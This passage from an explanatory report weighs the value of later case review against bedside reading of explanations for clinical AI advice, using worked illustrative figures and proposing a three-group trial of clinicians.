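Reviewing finished cases takes no time away from urgent decisions, but it comes too late to correct the errors it finds. It helps calibrate trust mainly by letting staff compare their expectations with results. Suppose a doctor believes that an AI is right in 95% of cases, but a follow-up of 100 cases finds that it was right in 80. Its true accuracy is then probably between about 71% and 87%, so the tally alone gives her good reason to trust it less.

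Explanations are useful when staff want to know which advice to distrust. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 patients in 100, and a loose oxygen sensor is the cause for two of those 20. A reviewer who sees that the AI relied heavily on an implausible reading can warn colleagues to check the sensor. A sample of 10 cases where the advice proved wrong has about a 65% chance of including this fault, compared with only 18% for 10 cases chosen at random.

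Staff who concentrate on the AI's errors may forget that most of its advice is right, and start to reject good advice. Reviewers should therefore include cases where a doctor wrongly overruled the AI, and remind staff how often it is right. The feedback will still be uneven, because a patient's return to hospital suggests that the advice to discharge him was wrong, but nobody learns whether a patient who was admitted would have recovered at home.

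Later review could save a lot of time. Reviewing 10 cases for five minutes each takes 50 minutes, as long as reading a 30-second explanation for each of 100 patients. If reading explanations at the bedside catches half of the AI's errors, it prevents 10 errors per 100 patients. If the review finds the sensor fault and staff then catch half of the errors that fault causes, they prevent only one per 100. Over 1,000 patients, bedside reading would take 500 minutes and prevent 100 errors, while the review would take 50 minutes, plus the time spent checking sensors, and prevent 10. Later review therefore takes little time if its lessons last, but it can replace only a small part of the checking at the bedside because it helps only with faults that recur.

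These figures are invented, and direct evidence that such reviews improve later decisions is lacking. EASA's guidance specifies what to record but includes no trial of whether people decide better after reviewing it. Experiments on feedback provide only hints. Participants in the vehicle tasks got feedback after every mission and used the fuller display well in some respects, but no group went without feedback, so its effect is unknown. In Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment, seeing an AI make errors lowered people's trust more than their reliance. A review might likewise change what doctors think of a tool without changing how they use it during the next rush.

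A fair test would divide clinicians into three groups. One would review past cases with the outcomes alone, another would also see the explanations, and the third would review nothing. Some weeks later, all of them would judge new cases in the time they normally have, and the researchers would count how often they accepted the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong. Comparing the first two groups would show whether clinicians learned anything from the explanations that they did not learn from the outcomes alone.
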